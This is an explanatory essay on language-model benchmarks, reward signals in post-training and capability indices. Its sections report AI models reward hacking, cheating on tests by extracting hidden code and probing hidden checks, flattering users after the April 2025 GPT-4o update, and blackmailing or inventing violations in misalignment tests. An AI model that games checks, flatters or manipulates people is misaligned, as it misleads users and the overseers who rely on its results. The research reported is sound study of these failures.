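The ImageNet result may not hold for language models. ImageNet came with its own training images, which most competitors used, so a higher score usually meant a better method. Language model developers choose their own training text and seldom disclose it, so a higher score may only mean that the model trained on more text relevant to the test.

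Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared the rankings of 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, before and after every model had trained on each benchmark's own practice questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 (agreement on about 76% of model pairs) for the models as released to 0.76 (about 88%) after the training. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

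A base model's loss before this training also predicted its task results afterwards. Unequal practice may therefore partly explain the weak connection between loss and task scores described in the previous section.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares how language models rank on different mathematics tests. Their ranking on GSM8K matched their ranking on GSM-plus-mini, a set of altered GSM8K problems, without any extra preparation. It matched their ranking on MathQA, a different test, only after the researchers had prepared all the models in the same way, with a method that needs no training data. This suggests that rankings can carry over to a new version of the same test, much as they did on ImageNet, but are less likely to carry over to a different test. Developers rely on rankings carrying over to different tests when they use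 a benchmark to stand for general capability.

Equal practice measures what a model could achieve after tuning, but most users get the model as released. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks where training gave odd results, such as no improvement in over a fifth of the models, so agreement across all benchmarks may be lower. The method also requires permission to train the models, which outsiders often don't have for commercial models. Randomised private tests are a simpler way to prevent contamination, but a developer can still train on similar tasks.

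### Ideas whose value shows late

Another objection is that benchmark competition deprives ideas of support when they take a long time to show their value. A new method usually has to compete with one that many people have spent years tuning. If it scores poorly at first, its inventors may struggle to get the funding or processors to develop it further.

Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that a model can improve without its benchmark score rising. On MMLU, models from before November 2023 stayed near chance until pretraining compute reached about 10²² operations. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a twentieth of that compute. A team working between those two budgets could have doubled its efficiency and seen no change in its MMLU score. For example, the Pythia models' scores as released did not indicate that a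 larger model would be any better.

The historical evidence is harder to interpret. Quanta Magazine describes a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from the American defence research agency DARPA, on which the leading AI methods failed to beat simple statistical ones. The result contributed to a long decline in funding. But the statistical methods were better at the time, and another benchmark, ImageNet, convinced the field of the value of neural networks in 2012. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024, from interviews and computational analyses of AI research, that benchmarking had discouraged exploration beyond scaling up deep learning. Their history makes the claim credible, but it can't show how many good ideas the field lost, because researchers who abandon a method after poor early scores leave no record of what it might have achieved.

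## Rewards in post-training: human approval, checked answers and graded steps

Post-training by reinforcement learning optimises its target far more strongly than comparing a few candidates by score does. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. If an answer gets a high reward because of a flaw in the scoring, the algorithm makes the model more likely to exploit that flaw again.

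A model can learn to cheat quickly. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating on nearly every problem by the end of training, which normally lasted 24 steps.

Developers take the reward from a learned model of human approval, an automatic check of the final answer, or grades for each step of the reasoning.

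### Learned human approval

People can't read every answer a model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments about which of two answers is better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer by how much people would probably like it. They then use the scores to train the language model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model's score before the results stop improving. Having people judge the results at every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and the researchers treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised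 a language model against the smaller reward models.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model itself. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, using the KL divergence. This takes the answers that the optimised system gives and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. For best-of-*n* selection it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward over the starting model followed these curves:

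*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*) for best-of-*n* selection

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constants differ between the two methods, but in both, *a* describes the initial gain and *b* describes the losses that build up as the answers move away from the starting model's.

True reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n* selection, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the reward is *a*²/(4*b*). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, so the peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where the reward is *b* times that distance. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

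The table works through best-of-*n* selection with the invented constants *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| Answers compared | KL divergence | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Comparing ten answers gives 83% of the largest possible gain. Beyond 147, comparing more answers makes the chosen answer worse, although the reward model's score for it keeps rising. For reinforcement learning with the invented constants *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, true reward would peak at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 and return to zero when *d* is 7.4.

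Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers that are too long. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because in the earlier example of picking the best of 100 candidates, where the errors were normal and independent of the true value, a higher score always meant a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues' explanation also fits their finding that larger reward models had a smaller *b*. In the table's example, halving *b* would double both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs.

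Developers often reduce the reward by a penalty for KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Periodically training a new reward model on fresh comparisons should help more. If the constants stay the same each round, splitting the distance *d* into *k* rounds adds *bd* log *k* to the true reward. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the true reward at *d* = 2.7 from 1.36 to about 2.3. Gao and colleagues calculated this benefit but did not test it, and they expect it to hold only up to some number of rounds.

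The experiments somewhat weaken Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-*n* selection using at most 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. But they had a true reward to fit the curve to. A developer working with real people has to keep paying for new judgements of the optimised answers. People can also prefer an answer that only looks right, and the experiments left out this source of error.

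Later work extended the result to methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts on the answers in place of the true reward. A quadratic curve in *d*, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-*n* selection, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the fall and may have made it worse.

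*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. Gao and colleagues had varied this number without finding a clear rule. In the paper's theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of the KL divergence, *K*, whichever is smaller. A developer should therefore let *K* grow only as fast as log *M*.

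Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The peak reward closely followed √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. In its simplest form, this rule implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. With the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. They haven't yet tested the rule on human comparisons or by training a model with the reward, so it is a rough guide to how much extra optimisation more data can justify.

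### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a reward based on approval went wrong in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the product. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

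A small shift in the weights given to different reward signals can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.74 against 0.66. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68, and training then makes flattery more common, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

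Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its word for this eagerness to please. It had to weigh the testers' impressions against the numbers, and it released the update because of the positive user reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

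The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to collect approval was likely to do well in it. The only warning sign was the impressions of testers, who weren't simply rating whether they liked an answer. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users who rate an answer seconds after reading it can't yet know whether the advice will turn out well.

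The ratings' contribution is uncertain. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, said that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, and reported no experiment that removed only the new signal. It changed its release process by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block a release over sycophancy concerns even when its metrics look good.

### Checked final answers

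For mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace learned approval with a program that compares the model's final number with the known result, or runs the model's code against tests. These checks take little compute, and they accept a correct answer even when the working is unusual, whereas a reward model may misjudge an answer unlike its earlier examples. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek gave related reasons to avoid learned reward models. It had found that they were open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them used more compute and complicated the process.

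But code can pass an incomplete set of tests and still fail in use, and a model that works with files and tools may find a way to satisfy a check without doing the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often models do this on multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or processing data, that can be completed honestly or with a shortcut. Thaman gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek the same tools and didn't mention cheating in the instructions.

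The share of cases with a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model did only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, and a model that takes no shortcuts in 75 independent runs could still have a true rate of up to about 4%.

R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, another model in the study, have the same design and pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, while V3's post-training relied mainly on example answers. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. The comparison is good evidence that post-training makes a large difference, but Thaman points out that it can't isolate the effect of checked rewards because the models differ in their whole post-training.

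Better checks greatly reduce cheating. When Thaman closed off the most obvious shortcuts, the cheating rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. However, models that had almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

Difficulty also matters in training. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its attempts and always gets the reward when it does. If its honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, cheating accounts for about 8% of the rewarded attempts. If they succeed only 10% of the time, cheating accounts for 34%. The algorithm strengthens whatever earned the reward, so it reinforces the same tendency to cheat much more on hard tasks.

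Most of the models in Thaman's study date from 2024 and 2025. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own report about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rates of cheating on tasks that have no honest solution. Some of the trials used instructions that discouraged cheating.

| Model | Coding, no such instruction | Coding, with instruction | Computer use, no such instruction | Computer use, with instruction |
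|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Most of these rates are well above the highest in Thaman's study, probably because the model can only give up or cheat on such tasks. The newer model cheated less in all four conditions, and the instruction worked better on it. But the coding figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests as few as 40 attempts each, so the difference between 45.0% and 37.5% may be due to chance.

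### Whether the habit spreads

A developer who finds that a model has exploited a flaw in the reward can fix the flaw and train again, but that may not be enough if the model has learned a more general habit.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to cheat in one way makes it cheat in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others, using coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker. After this training, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models exploited the unfamiliar flaws significantly more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat. Alibaba's Qwen models showed this increase only when asked to cheat.

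Cheating can also persist within a session, without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, while remembering the earlier ones. Models often needed several games to discover that they could cheat, and once they had cheated, they were much more likely than usual to cheat again. This is partly because the usual rate includes models that never cheat.

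More worryingly, a model trained to cheat on coding tests may also behave badly in situations unrelated to coding. Researchers at Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025, and Jose and Stastny reproduced it with Meta's open Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested whether the trained models would try to blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a monitoring system, or invent a violation by a human colleague to gain influence. They combined these results with eight ratings from simulated conversations into one misbehaviour score, which rose as the models learned to cheat but not in runs where they never learned to.

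The spread of misbehaviour depended on how the training presented cheating. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their misbehaviour score stayed close to that of models that hadn't learned to.

Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own cheating. Yet the models that then learned to cheat misbehaved more than those not trained on the documents. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The interviews about the model's beliefs were therefore a misleading proxy for how it would respond to later training.

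The experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is. The models received hints about how to cheat and trained on tests that honest work couldn't pass, and there were only four or five runs per condition. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports consistent cheating by open models but inconsistent misbehaviour elsewhere, and no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. A developer should therefore treat cheating in training as a reason to test the model's behaviour more widely, and shouldn't rely on changing the instructions to contain it.

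### Graded reasoning steps

Checking only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. Asked for 15% of 80, a model might write that 10% is 8, that 5% is 5, and that together they make 12. The answer is right, but 5% of 80 is 4, and 8 plus 5 is 13. With a reward based on the final answer, this solution earns as much as a fully correct one, whereas a grader that checks each step would mark both errors.

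Grading the steps also gives the training algorithm more information. If a model gets each of 30 steps right 95% of the time, independently, only 21% of its solutions will be free of errors. Most of the others will contain only one or two wrong steps. If any error spoils the answer, a final-answer reward gives all of these solutions zero and doesn't identify the wrong steps.

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared rewarding final answers with rewarding reasoning steps on school mathematics, before developers trained large models on checked answers at today's scale. They distinguished final-answer error from trace error, meaning mistakes in the reasoning. Rewarding final answers reduced final-answer error efficiently because it required fewer human labels. Feedback on the steps, or a learned approximation of that feedback,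 helped to get the reasoning right as well.

DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and decided against them for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic graders may not be good enough and human grading doesn't scale. Finally, a model can exploit a learned step grader (reward hacking), so the developer would have to keep retraining the grader.

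The third objection is the problem that Gao and colleagues measured, since a learned step grader is another reward model. DeepSeek called hacking inevitable in this case, but the evidence from Gao and colleagues doesn't go that far. True reward rose before it fell in their experiments, so moderate optimisation against a learned grader can still help. DeepSeek found step graders useful for ranking a few finished answers, which optimises against them much less than training does. Its experience is good evidence about the resources step graders need at large scale, but it comes from one company's attempt.

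Step rewards may also make cheating harder to detect. In 72% of the cases of reward hacking that Thaman recorded, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification for the shortcut, often presenting it as ordinary problem-solving. Developers can search for these justifications, but if the reward also depends on how proper each step looks, the model could learn to leave them out and still take the shortcut.

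### Which reward suits which task

Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and rewarding the process otherwise. Arithmetic with known answers has such a measure. Code has one only if the tests cover what users need, so a developer should first improve the tests, prevent the model from accessing them, and read a sample of the solutions that pass, especially on the hardest problems.

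Grading each step is worth the effort when people will use the reasoning itself. For example, a tutoring system that reaches the right answer through a false step teaches the pupil that false step. Step grades also suit work whose result nobody can check quickly, if the people or programs doing the grading can reliably recognise mistakes.

Tone, clarity and tact can't be checked against a correct answer, so a developer has to train the model on people's judgements. It should then limit how far training moves the model from its starting point, collect new comparisons of the model's latest answers, and use a measure that isn't part of the reward to decide when to stop. For a chatbot, experienced testers could provide that measure by judging whole conversations for accuracy and sound advice, without seeing how users had rated them.

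## How one number for general capability is built

A reward covers the tasks its designers wrote it for, and a benchmark covers one kind of work at roughly one level of difficulty. A developer that wants to know whether its new model is more capable overall than last year's needs a broader measure that stays useful for longer. Leading models can reach high scores on a new test within months, as they did on SWE-bench Pro, and once they all score near the top, their scores no longer show which is more capable. If the developer moves to a harder test, it can't compare the new scores with the old ones, because nobody knows which score on the old test corresponds to 40% on the new one.

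A wider range of question difficulty only partly helps. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive to small differences, but only near that level of difficulty. If the same number of questions is spread over many levels, each level has few questions and the results are noisier.

Three widely used measures handle this differently. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates how hard each benchmark is and places all of them on one scale. METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages scores from a set of tests and replaces those that no longer distinguish between models.

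### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI borrowed its method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them by the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The table shows the expected scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an illustrative slope of 0.2 per point.

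| Capability | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

An increase in capability from 140 to 150 raises the score by 38 percentage points, but an increase from 160 to 170 raises it by less than two, which noise could easily hide. Slopes vary a good deal between real benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

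Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Epoch estimates them all together from the scores. This works because some models took more than one benchmark. Suppose every slope is 0.2. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a newer model scores 88% on that benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and the newest model scores 50% on the hard one. The newer model's capability is then 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 5 points below the hard one's. The benchmarks are therefore 15 points apart in difficulty, and the oldest and newest models, which never took the same benchmark, are 15 points apart in capability.

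The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to these two. For each model it reports an average estimate and a 90% range. An estimate can shift slightly when results for other models are added, because Epoch refits everything at once.

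A specialist model gets a low index. Suppose a model is tested on eight benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, and scores 95% on the two in mathematics and 27% on the other six. Its index is about 140, the same as for a model that scores 50% on all eight. Epoch AI acknowledges this and also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. This model's mathematics index would be about 155.

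### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty directly instead of inferring it from models' scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits the model's success rate to the length of the task:

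probability of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time people need to complete a task, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The curve has the same shape as Epoch's, with the logarithm of task length in place of estimated difficulty.

If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, a model should succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. It should reach 80% success only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 is close to this example, since METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes.

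The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of about that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

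The measure is least reliable at the top end, where the leading models now are. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The choice of tasks also strongly affects the measured horizon. METR's January 2026 revision of the task set raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR has published. Four long research-engineering tasks, on which the model did far better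 than its predecessor, account for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

A better model can even get a shorter horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The formula assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. A developer that optimised only the 50% horizon would have no reason to fix these failures.

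### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules had an even larger effect on the measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon under three scoring rules.

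| How the cheating runs count | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes rewards the model for defeating the test and gives a result far outside the range the tasks can measure. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a developer could change the result without changing the model's abilities.

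METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the time horizon contributed little, although it was designed to support this kind of conclusion.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The third measure is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, introduced in November 2026. The tests fall into four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the average.

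| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows across business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source projects (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, work through a command line (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); CritPt v2, physics problems (10%) |
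| General | AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding made-up answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, very hard exam questions (10%) |

For example, Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 with scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. The model's index is the average of these four scores, 26.0.

Most of the tests give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces ratings, largely from comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis converts a rating to a score with (rating − 500)/2000, limited to between 0 and 1. A model rated 1000 therefore gets 25%, and another 100 rating points add 0.75 points to its index. If the divisor were 1000, they would add 1.5 points. The conversion therefore affects how much AA-Briefcase counts towards the index, in addition to its weight in the table of percentages.

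Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. According to The Decoder, the highest score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3. On version 4.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in Artificial Analysis' July 2026 comparison. On version 4.3, released in September, Artificial Analysis gave them 50 and 47. Harder tests and new weights lowered both scores and widened the gap between them from one point to three. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that, after one change to the models used as graders, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7.

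Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 53 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of its index. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on version 5.0, which uses a different set of tests, so the scores don't show that the first two models are twice as good.

### The builder's choices and how a developer could exploit them

All three measures depend on decisions that could reasonably have gone another way.

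| Choice | Epoch Capabilities Index | Time horizon | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | About 50 benchmarks scored from 0 to 1 | 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Nine tests, mainly of English text |
| Weights | The fit gives more to steep, less noisy benchmarks | Each task in a large family of similar tasks counts for less | Artificial Analysis sets them |
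| Harness | Varies, because scores come from Epoch, public leaderboards and developers | METR picks one for each model after trying it on separate tasks | The same for all models on a given test |
| Missing scores | Left out, but a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% | METR runs the whole set and repeats runs that broke down | Up to 30 retries, and no published result if persistent faults affected it |

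Because Epoch leaves missing scores out, a developer can raise its model's index by publishing only its best results. Epoch limits this by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. A developer could also concentrate on steep benchmarks. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy and a model scores about 50% on both, then under Epoch's formula ten more percentage points on ARC-AGI raise the index about 2.6 times as much as ten more on WeirdML. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index understates how far open models are behind.

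A few tasks of the right length are enough to change a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, METR's data contained only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public. A developer could train on those topics, perhaps without meaning to influence the result. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so developers' ordinary training already resembles the test. Such training does not necessarily help with other kinds of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

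The Artificial Analysis index is the easiest to raise, because developers can calculate from its test weights how much a gain on any test would add. A gain of 20 percentage points on FrontierCode adds 3 points to the index, as much as a 3-point gain on every test. On version 4.3, the joint leaders were 3 points ahead of the fourth-placed model. A model may also score higher on the component for avoiding made-up answers by declining to answer more often, without knowing any more.

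Partial credit can also make a score overstate how useful a model is. AutomationBench-AA scores each workflow by the share of its objectives that the model completes, and gives zero if the model breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% in September but fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. A half-finished workflow may be of little use to the user.

Artificial Analysis prevents memorisation by using tests with private questions or answers, which made up 45% of the index's weight in version 4.3. However, a developer can still train its model on similar tasks.

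### Whether a point always means the same amount

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so going from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as going from 100 to 110. In the formula, this means that a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, that factor is about 7.4.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale, including this one, has units that measure capability itself. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. For a capability scale to have equal units like this, the score would have to track almost perfectly what the test measures, and what the test measures would have to be almost identical to the capability people care about. Scores can rank capability under much weaker conditions. If one pupil gets 6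 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better.

In Epoch's index, the spacing between models comes from the assumed S-shaped curve relating capability to benchmark score. On the benchmark in the earlier table, the curve places models that score 50%, 88% and 98% at intervals of 10 points. If score rose with capability in a straight line, the second gap would be about a quarter of the first. The data hardly favour either shape. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compared the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and both explained about 87% of the variation in scores.

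According to the essay, this is a minor problem, because most models have some scores in the middle range, where the two shapes nearly agree. The larger concern in the essay is that people design new benchmarks to separate the current models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many test the step-by-step reasoning that developers were then training for. This could make capability appear to accelerate in 2024 even if it grew steadily. METR's task set also joins short, simple tasks to longer ones that may separate models more sharply, so the acceleration it shows around the same time may have a similar cause. This evidence is far from conclusive, according to the essay, since a real acceleration would look much the same, but it weakens the argument that two independent measures confirm each other.

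Time horizons raise the problem in another form. They have a true zero, and a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, but the data don't determine whether a linear or logarithmic scale shows capability. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, would be a bigger advance over Opus 4.5, at 293, than Opus 4.5 was over having no AI at all, which few people would accept. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, and progress looks like a nearly straight line, much as it does on Epoch's index.

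The argument seems right about the sizes of differences between models, but many useful conclusions need only the models' order. For example, the claim that open models reached a certain commercial model's level eight months after its release relies on the index only for the date they reached it, since the gap is measured in months. The same applies to claims about the compute needed to reach a fixed level. METR's trend also holds as a statement about task length, because the length of tasks that models complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Equal units are necessary for claims that capability itself is accelerating, or that one release was twice the advance of another.

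The ranking of models can also depend on how the tests are weighted. On version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific programming test, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench, so a small change in the weights could have put either one first.

A tied score may be all a buyer needs to choose between two models. Astra cost $3.26 per task on that version of the index and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so a buyer who trusts the weights can choose Astra without knowing what a point is worth. If Fable 5.1 had scored 56, the buyer would need to know what the three extra points are worth in its own work, which the index doesn't measure.

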